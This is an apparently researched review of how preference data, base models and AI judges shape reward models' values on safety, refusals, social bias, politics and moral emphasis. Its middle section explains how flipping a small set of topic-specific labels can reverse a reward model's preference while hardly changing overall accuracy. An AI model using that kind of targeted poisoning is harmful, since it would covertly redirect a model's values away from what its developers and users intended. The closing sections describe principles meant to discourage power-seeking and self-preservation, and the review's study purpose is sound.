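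Without repeated runs, a gap of five or six points in safety scores is weak evidence that one dataset teaches safer preferences than another. Reward models trained on just the general, science or non-English part of HelpSteer3 each scored at least 93.5 on safety, but the model trained on all three parts scored 88.0. The preferences in the three parts may have interfered with each other, or that training run may have turned out badly. The researchers give only one result for each combination of data, as do Shen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues.

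### Random label errors and errors about one topic

In another test, Shen and colleagues introduced the random label errors mentioned earlier, keeping the prompts and answers the same. For each combination of dataset and base model, the table shows accuracy on held-out pairs when 30% of labels were swapped, as a percentage of the highest accuracy for that combination.

| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
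|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%. Keeping 95% of that leaves it at 66.5%, so it loses less than a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% leaves it at about 55%, so it loses about three-quarters of that advantage. The lowest figure in the table may be a fluke, though, since the chat version of the same model kept 92.7% on the same data.

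On RewardBench, the Chat and Safety scores barely changed until 40% of the labels were wrong. A simple calculation shows why random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If annotators prefer an answer with probability q and a share p of labels is swapped at random, the proportion of labels that favour the answer becomes

p + (1 − 2p)q

If q is 80% and p is 30%, that is 62%. A reward model that fits these labels gives the preferred answer an advantage of 0.49 instead of 1.39. It still ranks the answers correctly, but the smaller advantage would have less influence on the policy.

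Errors about a single topic, by contrast, could reverse a model's preference on that topic with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose 5% of a dataset's pairs compare answers for and against more immigration, and annotators favour one side 80% of the time. If someone reverses only these labels, 5% of the dataset's labels are wrong, but the score difference on immigration changes from +1.39 to −1.39. A model that learned this perfectly would agree with the original labels on 20% of the immigration pairs instead of 80%, so its accuracy on the whole dataset would fall by just 3 points, which is easy to overlook. The LMArena experiment by Movva and colleagues is a real example, in which swapping only 1,000 labels about refusals changed the Safety score by 37 points.

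Random label errors can also be a problem for rare topics. Suppose a dataset has 25 pairs on a topic and annotators favour one side 80% of the time. The chance that most labels favour the other side is less than 0.1%. With 30% of labels swapped at random, it rises to about 11%. A reward model whose accuracy over tens of thousands of pairs holds up despite label errors may therefore still not have learned the annotators' views on a topic that rarely comes up.

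In a further test, Shen and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the two answers in each pair were, then trained models on only the less similar pairs. For base models with at least a billion parameters, training on these pairs worked about as well as training on a random sample of the same size, so greater contrast between answers in general may not be useful. But the result doesn't show whether more contrast in political stance or moral emphasis would change a model's values, because the embeddings measure all kinds of similarity and the researchers tested only accuracy.

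### Score shifts and mixed datasets

Accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, also looked at the size and direction of score differences. They treated the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF as two datasets and added Open Assistant, WebGPT and OpenAI's summary comparisons. They trained Pythia-1.4B separately on each of the five datasets, with roughly 40,000 pairs each.

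Zeng and colleagues tested the five reward models on the harmlessness data. Compared with the untrained model's score differences, those of the model trained on harmlessness had shifted in one direction, and those of the other four had shifted in another. The spread of scores also varied considerably among the other four. The same company built both halves of HH-RLHF using answers from similar models, so the contrast between the halves is probably due more to their different tasks and conversations than to who built the dataset.

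The researchers next tried two ways of combining the datasets. They averaged the scores of the five separate reward models, and they also trained one reward model on all five datasets. The table gives accuracy on the harmlessness data.

| Base model | Trained on harmlessness only | Average of five models | One model trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 69.1% | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70.8% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
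| Llama 2 7B | 74.8% | 54.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.8% | 49.4% | 73.9% |

Averaging the scores almost erased the preference for harmless answers. Conflicting values may only partly explain this, since averaging also lowered accuracy on the other four datasets. Some models may have added noise when judging unfamiliar tasks, and models with widely spread scores would have had more influence on the average.

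A single model trained on all the data did much better. It can learn to reward different things in different kinds of conversation, whereas an average applies all five sets of preferences to every answer. The audits found that HH-RLHF's labels favour refusals and LMArena's disfavour them, but contradictory preferences like these don't have to cancel out if the prompts indicate which ones apply. Larger base models seem better at learning from mixed data, as mixing lowered the score by 4.5 points for the smallest model and 0.9 for the largest. However, LMArena was not one of the five datasets, and its harmful requests may be harder to tell apart from those in HH-RLHF.

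Mixing tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable. With Llama 2 7B, the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates on the harmlessness data was 0.039 for the mixed model and 0.023 for the model trained on harmlessness data alone. Two reward models can therefore rank answers about equally well but differ in how strongly they reward harmlessness, which also affects what the policy learns.

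### Race and gender cues

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a dataset can determine the direction of a social preference. The researchers added short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the beginning of answers. In the first test, the two answers in a pair differed only in the added statement, so an unbiased reward model would prefer each version half the time. In the second, the answers themselves differed, and the researchers measured how much the statements changed the model's accuracy.

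They trained reward models on HH-RLHF and on data from four Reddit forums in Stanford SHP, where upvotes determine which comment counts as better. For one of these forums, on legal advice, they used seven base models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Here are some results for Llama 2 7B trained on that forum:

- It preferred the "woman" version of an answer to the "man" version about 90% of the time, and to the version with no statement about 99% of the time.
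- It preferred the "black" version to the "white" version about 79% of the time.
- Its accuracy was normally 79%, but fell by 18 points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman."

The 99% figure measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. Even a small score advantage would produce it if the advantage appeared for nearly every answer. The third result is a better measure of strength. If the statement had outweighed everything else, the model would almost always have scored the worse answer higher, but it scored the better one higher about 61% of the time.

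To find out where the preferences came from, Kumar and colleagues also asked the base models directly, before any preference training, which answer was better. The base models differed in their preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models were much more alike. They favoured "woman" over "man" and, a little less consistently, "black" over the other racial groups.

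Reward models trained on HH-RLHF ranked the answers differently. They gave the highest scores to answers with no statement about gender, and scored "woman" at least as high as "man". The results for race were noisier, but "black" generally scored lowest, while "white" scored about the same as no statement. So the same base models could rank "black" high or low depending on the dataset.

The HH-RLHF instructions may explain part of this. They told crowdworkers never to reward a model for claiming to have a family, and a chatbot that says it is a woman is similarly claiming to be human. That would explain why these models preferred answers with no statement, but not why they preferred "white" to "black". The red-teaming conversations contain many attacks about race, but they seem unlikely to be the source of that preference, because the statements affected accuracy much less in models trained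 on the harmlessness half alone than in models trained on the whole dataset.

In the before-and-after comparison, the researchers measured the base models' preferences through the probabilities of the words "1" and "2", but the reward models' through scores, so some of the convergence could come from the change in method. That change can't explain why the Reddit data and HH-RLHF produced opposite orders, though, because the researchers tested all the trained models in the same way.

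The base model still somewhat affected how consistent the bias was. On the legal advice data, the average departure from an even split for gender ranged from 0.36 with Falcon-7B to 0.48 with Flan-T5-Large, out of a maximum of 0.5. Each result comes from a single trained model, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

The researchers also changed the data to remove the bias. They made three extra copies of each pair, added randomly chosen statements to the two answers and left the label unchanged, so that the statements no longer predicted the label. In Llama 2 7B, this brought the preferences between the gender groups close to zero and greatly reduced the effect on accuracy, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. Random statements about race also made the model less sensitive to gender, but by less. However, the retrained models showed a marked preference for answers with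 no statement, which models trained on the original Reddit data had scored lowest.

### Political and moral preferences

Experiments on political preferences are much rarer. Fulay and colleagues trained three sizes of Pythia on the four datasets of true and false statements described earlier. They ran each combination on five different splits of the data, for a total of 60 training runs. Theirs is the only one of these dataset comparisons to repeat every combination.

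The four datasets cover facts about people and places from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and very obvious facts written by language models. Despite these differences, 11 of the 12 combinations leaned left on average. A political lean can therefore appear even when the labels express no political preference, so developers can't rule one out by showing that their dataset contains no politics.

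The lean again varied by topic. On average, left-leaning statements scored 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones when the topic was labour unions, but 0.15 points lower when it was the death penalty. A general preference for the tone of left-leaning statements would not explain that reversal.

Changing the dataset reversed the direction of the bias in Kumar and colleagues' results, but here four quite different datasets nearly always produced a bias in the same direction. This makes a shared cause seem more likely than something peculiar to one dataset. But all four datasets rewarded truth, so the experiment can't show how much ordinary preference data would change the bias. A dataset in which annotators often compared answers about abortion or taxes might have a much larger effect.

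Christian and colleagues studied moral emphasis in reward models trained on two datasets, Skywork's and Unified-Feedback, but mainly to learn about the influence of the base model. None of the dataset comparisons here trains several base models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer and then tests them on political statements or moral words. Shen and colleagues' 16 combinations of dataset and base model would be a good starting point, because they could be scored on Fulay and colleagues' political statements and Christian and colleagues' word lists without further training. A reliable answer would still need several runs of each combination.

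## Experiments that keep the dataset and change the base model

The opposite experiment keeps the preference data fixed and trains reward models from different base models. Any differences between the reward models must then come from the base models, including how each one responds to the training. Christian and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind on values. They had compared ten published reward models and found that those built from Llama ranked agency words (individual goals) higher, while those built from Gemma ranked communion words (relationships) higher. Before training any reward models of their own, they checked whether the base models already differed in this way.

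### The same difference before any preference training

A language model gives every token a probability of coming next, so researchers can ask it for the greatest thing ever and see how likely each word is as the answer. Christian and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using their 54 prompts and the 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both models. They ranked the nouns by log probability, which gives the same order as ranking by probability.

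When prompted for something good, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were prompted for something bad. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions differed in this way, so instruction tuning can't be the only source of the difference. It probably comes from the pretraining text, but the models also differ in size, vocabulary and design, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the text.

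The statistical tests treat each prompt as a separate observation, as they did for the published reward models, so they provide little evidence about other models from the same families.

The match also does not prove that reward models inherit the difference. The reward head is new, so a preference can carry over only through the base model's representations. The log probabilities are what we would expect if that happened.

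### Treating one language model as a reward for another

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models with a method borrowed from the mathematics of policy training. For a given prompt, with π₁ for the reference model, π₂ for the trained policy, r for the score and Z for the number that rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the ideal policy described earlier is

π₂(y) = π₁(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

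Taking logarithms and rearranging gives DPO's implicit reward plus a second term:

r(y) = β × log(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula also applies when the second model wasn't trained from the first. For almost any two language models, it gives the reward that would turn one into the other. The researchers could therefore take Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, and sort tokens by this implicit reward as they had sorted them by the scores of real reward models.

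The plain log ratio has a practical flaw, however. Suppose Gemma gives a piece of computer code a probability of 10⁻¹² as the answer and Llama gives it 10⁻⁸. The log ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever produce that answer. A word that Gemma gives 2% and Llama gives 30% has a log ratio of only 2.7. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second. They call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

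½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

This is 0.16 × 2.71, or about 0.43, for the word that goes from 2% to 30%, and less than one ten-millionth for the piece of code. Swapping the two models only changes the sign, so the tokens most typical of Llama are at one end of the list and those most typical of Gemma are at the other.

To test the mixture-weighted log-ratio on a known change, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer their prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the altered model with the original, the measure ranked all ten words at the top and gave no noticeable score to words from the other moral lists. This was a fairly easy test, because the altered model answered every new test prompt with one of the ten words, a much bigger change than one would expect between two ordinary language models.

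The researchers applied the measure to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Of the 85,517 tokens that the models share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second from last, just above the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers did not choose these words in advance, so this is good evidence that the contrast between the two published reward models was not a coincidence. The table compares the same Llama model with three sizes of Gemma. Positive scores mean that Llama gives the word more probability, and negative scores mean that Gemma does.

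| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 |

Christian and colleagues repeated this for all 21 combinations of Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time, and the gap mostly grew as either model got larger.

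The growth doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values. The Llama model is the same in every row of the table, so the score for "Freedom" rises only because larger Gemma models give that word less probability. They would also do this if they were just surer of their favourite answer. The 21 results also come from a single prompt, and models in one family probably share much of their training, so the results are closer to one comparison of two families than to 21 separate confirmations.

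Differences in vocabulary also complicate the lists. The tokens with the largest differences in Llama's favour include "Har", "Lib" and "Wis", presumably the beginnings of "Harmony", "Liberty" and "Wisdom". If Llama's tokenizer splits a word that Gemma's keeps whole, Llama's preference for that word appears under a fragment, and a count of whole words misses it. "Harmony" is a communion word, so such a count could understate Llama's preference for communion words.

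### Training reward models on identical comparisons

To test inheritance directly, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used Skywork's dataset, which has about 77,000 pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000. The two datasets have no pairs in common. Each run made two passes over its data, and they saved the model every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary each time.

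With the Skywork data, the Llama-based reward model again ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based one did, and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. Because both models learned from the same labels, the difference must have come from the base models. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few and then stayed about the same until the end of training.

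Each step used 16 pairs, so the first checkpoint came after 16,000 comparisons, and the gap could have been larger before training. The word ranks settled about a third of the way through, after roughly 50,000 comparisons. The reward models then trained on roughly 100,000 more, about three-quarters of which they had already seen, and the gap did not close, so more passes over the same data may not help much. If the learning rate fell during training, as is common, that could also have made the ranks settle.

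The words that changed rank the most suggest that the data made the two models more similar. Between the first and last checkpoints, the Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower. Some of this could be ordinary drift, since words that start near the top of a ranking have more room to fall than to rise.

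Individual words were much less stable than the averages. In the Llama-based model, the overall gap had levelled off by step 4,000, but about one in eight pairs of tokens still changed order between then and the end of training. The trained models also did not reproduce the contrast between "love" and "freedom" in their highest-ranked words. The Llama-based model's final top five included "LOVE", while the Gemma-based model's consisted of "Wonder", "sonder" and "Possibility" in various spellings. The evidence for inheritance is in the typical rank of many words and would be easy to miss or misread in a short list of the highest-ranked words.

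### How much data it takes to close the gap

More preference data reduced the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. HelpSteer2 and the Skywork collection are smaller than that, while HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are larger.

However, this figure applies to data that nobody had selected for agency or communion, and most of the pairs probably had little to do with either. The effect depends on how many comparisons bear on the preference in question, so a small set of well-chosen pairs could have a large effect, as in Movva and colleagues' experiment with refusal labels. Pairs that contrast individual achievement with relationships might close the gap much faster than 100,000 general ones, or reverse it.

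The researchers also found that the source of the data made little difference to the gap between the two base models on two categories of words. The source could still shift both models in the same direction. Suppose that communion words have a typical rank of 10,000 in the Gemma-based model and 20,000 in the Llama-based one after training on one dataset, and 40,000 and 50,000 after training on another. The gap is 10,000 places both times, although both models rank communion words much lower after training on the second dataset. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the dataset effects on race and gender that Kumar and colleagues found.

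The experiments also compare data sources less directly than they compare base models. The researchers trained on 77,000 pairs from Skywork but on 53,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback, so runs that used different sources also used different amounts of data. A moderate effect of the source could be hard to distinguish from the effect of quantity.

The researchers' use of low-rank adaptation may also have helped the inherited preferences survive. This form of fine-tuning freezes the base model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, which restricts how much the model's representations can change. Training all the weights might reduce the gap with less data, but the researchers didn't make that comparison. They also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, and the curve that shows the gap narrowing and levelling off comes from one prompt.

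Using identical settings for both base models has a drawback too, because the same learning rate may suit one model better than the other. The better-suited model would then learn more from the same labels, which could account for part of the remaining gap.

### Cases where the gap stayed open

The estimate of 100,000 pairs doesn't hold for every base model. In a smaller follow-up, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These models favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. During training on Skywork, the gap between Qwen and the other two didn't narrow and may have widened slightly. With Unified Feedback, the gap remained after 106,000 pairs.

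The Qwen-based models did not move towards the others, as would be expected if preference data simply erased the base model's influence. Each base model may generalise differently from the same comparisons, a possibility raised in the earlier discussion of neural networks. If so, more data of the same kind could leave the differences between the models in place or even widen them.

The gap also persisted in the published "love" and "freedom" models, despite more than 630,000 training pairs. The regulariser used in their training may have preserved inherited preferences by penalising changes to the representations that carry them, but this is a guess.

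Christian and colleagues cite a similar result for language models trained with RLHF. According to their summary, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Inside You Are Many Wolves*, tracked how models traded off competing values during training and found that the choice of base model had a lasting effect. The differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing. The result supports the idea that inherited values can last through preference training. However, it concerns policies, which start training with a language model's habits, whereas a reward model has to express those habits through a new head.

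It is less certain whether the agency and communion gap matters for ordinary answers, since a reward model normally scores paragraphs. Christian and colleagues note that searches for longer answers in their 2025 study gave similar results to the one-word searches. That is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would disagree about two full answers to a question about, for example, leaving a stable job to move closer to family. The researchers have released the trained models, so testing such pairs on them would be a straightforward next step.

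### Preferences about harmful requests

Safety preferences are better studied than agency and communion, and they allow a direct comparison between the effects of base model and dataset. While developing the *RewardBench 2* test, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models on Skywork's collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, the Tulu mixture of about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, or both. The base models included versions of Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the pretrained Llama 3.1. These versions were saved after three successive stages of that training, which were supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL).

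The table shows how often the reward models picked the right answer out of four on the Safety questions, where that answer is usually a refusal.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.3 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after RL | 81.8 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4 | 83.6 | 79.8 |

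Replacing the Tulu data with Skywork's raised the score by 5 to 9 points for every base model. Replacing Qwen with Llama raised it by about 8 points with either dataset. The two effects were therefore similar in size and roughly additive. Llama with Skywork data scored highest, and Qwen with Tulu data scored lowest.

Each figure is the best of several runs with different settings and random seeds, so gaps of two or three points may not mean much. The larger differences are more convincing because they recur across rows and columns. They could still change with other data, because the Skywork dataset includes pairs made specifically to teach refusal.

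Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from the pretrained versions of Llama and Qwen, using both datasets together. Their safety scores were almost equal, at 82.7 for Llama and 83.1 for Qwen. With the instruction-tuned versions, Llama scored 89.6 and Qwen 79.8. The two families differed on safety only after instruction tuning, whereas Llama and Gemma already differed on agency and communion after pretraining. Different values may enter a base model at different stages, so filtering the pretraining text might not affect all of them.

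In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, starting from 40 chat models with up to 10 billion parameters and choosing the learning rate separately for each. They studied accuracy on RewardBench, not values, but the benchmark's Safety category gives some indication of how much the reward models preferred refusals.

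Safety scores varied widely among reward models trained on the same ratings, from 71.1 for an early Mistral model to 89.7 for Falcon3-7B, counting only base models with at least 6 billion parameters. Part of this variation may reflect general ability, since a weak model can misjudge what is harmful without having a different preference about harm.

The researchers also compared several models made from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which keeps the pretraining constant:

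| Base model | RewardBench Safety |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.6 |
| Hermes 3 | 83.8 |
| Tulu 3, after SFT | 84.9 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 82.3 |
| Tulu 3, after RL | 83.5 |

All five later models gave scores about 18 to 20 points higher than the pretrained model, even though three developers had trained them in different ways. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 results, that the instruction-tuned base model already preferred safe answers.

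Instruction tuning made less difference in the experiment by Malik and colleagues, where the best Llama-based scores rose by only about 7 points. The tests were different, but the training data may also explain the smaller gain. HelpSteer2 is small and contains little about harm, so the reward model has to rely more on what its base model already learned. Skywork's refusal pairs can teach the preference to a model that doesn't have it.

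The training procedure can change which base model looks safer. Ahrabian and colleagues trained one version of each model to predict HelpSteer2's numerical ratings and another with the Bradley-Terry loss on the preferences from HelpSteer2-Preference, which covers the same answers. The table shows the Safety scores for the two base models that Christian and colleagues used.

| Base model | Trained on ratings | Trained on preferences |
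|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 87.7 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 79.9 | 67.6 |

Llama was ahead by 8 points with one procedure and behind by 17 with the other. Training on preferences gave much worse results for most models, and the Llama-based model's score of 50.8 is barely better than guessing, so it may have learned very little in that run. Even so, any claim that one model family makes safer reward models should specify the training method as well as the data.

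### Preference for the base family's own answers

Reward models may also favour answers that sound like their base model. To test this, Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and used their reward models to rank the eight answers to each prompt. They compared how different reward models ranked the same answers, because some of the eight language models were probably better than others and a high rank alone would not show favouritism.

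Reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own model family higher than reward models built from the other two did. The researchers describe this preference as slight but statistically significant. It appeared both in reward models trained on Tulu data and in those trained on Skywork data.

The data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu data favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on the Skywork data did. This is unsurprising because the Tulu data include answers from a Tulu model, and the developers had also used the data to train later Tulu models. A reward model can therefore come to favour a model family's answers because its base model belongs to that family or because its training comparisons include that family's answers.

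A bias towards familiar answers could lead to a political or moral preference if a model family's answers tend to share a stance. It might also be related to the agency and communion gap. If a base model often answered "freedom", a reward model that slightly favours what its base model would write would score that answer higher. Neither study tests this connection, but it would explain both results with one mechanism.

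In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity to style more finely. They calculated how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and subtracted the answer's typical predictability to the other nine. A high value means the answer is more characteristic of that model than of the others. They then checked whether these values correlated with the scores from five reward models.

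The correlations were weak, with an average absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, or about 1% of the variation in how it ranked the answers. For particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation, so some reward models penalise a recognisable style instead of rewarding it. Because the averages ignore sign, they show that reward models are sensitive to style, but not that each one favours the style of its own base model.

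The same researchers tested how often reward models prefer a wrong answer suggested by the user, using only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. Two of the reward models came from Skywork's second generation and shared a training process, but started from different base models. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B preferred the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and the one built on Qwen3 8B did so 24% of the time. The reward model that Malik and colleagues had trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did so 58% of the time.

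For this preference, changing the base family made a difference of 7 points, while changing the data and training process on a similar Llama model made a difference of 27 points. Size also mattered, as a much smaller Qwen-based model from the Skywork series preferred the user's wrong answer 43% of the time. Because of the filter, each reward model was tested on a somewhat different set of questions, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest, though, that a base model can strongly affect one preference and have much less effect on another.

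### When the policy comes from the same family

Developers have a practical reason to build the reward model and the policy from the same family. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine benchmark tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before this training. It reached about 60 with the better reward models built from Tulu and trained on the Tulu data, alone or with Skywork's added. It reached only 54.5 to 56.4 with reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although those reward models had some of the highest scores on RewardBench 2.

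If developers follow this advice, the policy starts with its family's leanings and then learns from a reward model that may share them. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model would help preserve those leanings. Christian and colleagues therefore argue that adjusting the penalty addresses only half the problem, because the reward model's scores can carry the same bias. The experiment with the Tulu policy measured only task performance, so how far the two influences reinforce each other is still untested.

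## Experiments on annotators, AI judges and their instructions

A few studies keep the answers as similar as possible and change only who compares them or which instructions the judges follow, rather than replacing the whole dataset. These studies come closest to showing what a developer could achieve by hiring different annotators or rewriting a rubric. However, many of them measure only the labels, and others measure only the finished policy, so it's important to check what each one tested.

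### People and AI judges

The main argument for replacing people with AI judges is that the two have a high overall rate of agreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared language models' verdicts on chatbot answers with those of 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

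An AI judge could reach that figure and still have different values. Random disagreements would do little harm, but if the disagreements were mostly about refusals or political questions, a reward model trained on the AI's labels could learn the opposite preference on those topics.

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates a similar problem with pairs of computer programs. Suppose people rate one pair 2 and another pair 4, and a language model rates them 4 and 2. The overall distribution of ratings is the same, but the model is wrong about both pairs. The researchers found that a model can match the "shape" of human opinion in this way without learning what drives particular decisions. For each pair, they measured disagreement among people as the average distance between two annotators' ratings, but measured a model's disagreement as its distance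 from the average human rating. This favours the models, because if ratings follow a normal distribution, a model that behaved exactly like one more annotator would have a disagreement score only about 70% as high as the human one.

Refusals are a more direct test of values. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimates how much different features of an answer change the chance that human judges and several language models will prefer it. Earlier work had found that language models prefer refusals of sensitive requests more than people do, and in this study the pattern was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect of fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it was about four percentage points lower for Claude than for people. The other models were closer to people.

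*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found the opposite tendency in a narrower set of cases. It examined pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, where the prompt came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and the annotators disagreed. When one answer complied and the other refused, AI judges tended to choose the one that complied. When both refused, the judges preferred refusals that offered some help to those that only stated an inability to comply.

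These results don't necessarily conflict. A judge could favour compliance on the pairs that divide people and still be stricter than people on the rest. The two studies also used different judges, and the 2024 judges worked from a prompt for ranking chatbots, which may have made them put more weight on usefulness.

*Diverging Preferences* also found that AI judges picked a winner about as often on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. This could matter a good deal for a reward model. Suppose annotators split evenly between complying with a type of request and refusing it. A reward model that fits their labels learns a score difference of about zero. If an AI judge chooses compliance on 80% of the same pairs, a reward model that fits the judge's labels learns a difference of 1.39, which is a fairly strong preference on a question that divided the annotators evenly.

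Both studies of refusals measured only labels. The four-point difference for Claude is much smaller than the contrast between HH-RLHF, whose labels favour refusals, and LMArena, whose labels strongly disfavour them. This comparison is rough because the features aren't identical, but it suggests that replacing people with an AI judge may change the treatment of harmful requests less than replacing the whole dataset would.

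AI judges also differ on moral questions. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) gave language models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare and compared their preferences with people's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the preferences closest to people's, and Google's PaLM 2 had the furthest. These models are now old, and choosing whom to spare is quite different from comparing two chatbot answers. Still, a developer who replaces one AI judge with another can't assume that the moral emphasis of the labels will stay the same.

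In a summary of Constitutional AI, Anthropic (2023) reported that crowdworkers often reward evasive replies to unethical requests, and that policies trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. However, the AI judge followed written principles, while Anthropic's crowdworkers had mostly decided for themselves what "harmless" meant, so the improvement could come from the judge, the principles or both.

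### How a judge applies a constitution

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned a list of principles into labels. Their judge was a language model with 175 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Its prompt contained worked examples of the task, followed by a question, one written principle and two answers marked A and B, and ended where the letter of the better answer should come next.

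The researchers took the probabilities that the judge gave to the two letters and rescaled them to sum to 1. They used the results as training targets in place of a simple choice. If q is the rescaled probability of A, the loss for the pair is

loss = −q × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.15. Then q is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when A scores 1.39 higher than B. The judge's confidence therefore determines how strong a preference the reward model should learn, even from a single pair.

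For each pair, the researchers drew one principle at random from a short list. The reward model isn't given the principle the judge used. If one principle gives a q of 0.9 on a certain kind of pair and another gives 0.5, the reward model will learn a value close to 0.7 over many such pairs. The reward model therefore learns an average of the judge's readings of the principles, and principles that conflict partly cancel out.

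A technical setting can also change the strength of a value. For one reward model, Kundu and colleagues limited the target probability q to between 0.4 and 0.6 on the harmlessness pairs, because this had led to more robust behaviour in earlier work. A reward model that fits those targets exactly gives the two responses in a pair scores that differ by at most 0.41, however sure the judge was.

### Five specific traits or the good of humanity

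Kundu and colleagues compared two constitutions. The first had four principles for each of five traits they wanted to discourage: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on having a self-identity. The second had nine general principles about the good of humanity, such as the question of which response is "less existentially risky for the human race".

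The same judge applied each constitution to the same questions and pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a 175-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels. They then tested the reward models on nine sets of questions about power, survival and similar subjects. Each question had a harmless answer and a risky one.

The general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits. They worked badly for self-identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. On 500 ordinary harmlessness comparisons, however, the general principles worked better than the specific ones. The answers and the judge were held fixed, so the choice of principles affected which safety preferences the reward model learned. This is the section's clearest evidence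 about instructions, because it comes from reward models and only the instructions varied.

The effect of the principles depended on the rest of the setup. In one test, the researchers kept the specific principles, the judge and the questions the same but used answers from models of three sizes. Answers from the smallest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, produced consistently better reward models than answers from the two larger ones, possibly because they were more varied and gave the judge more differences to compare.

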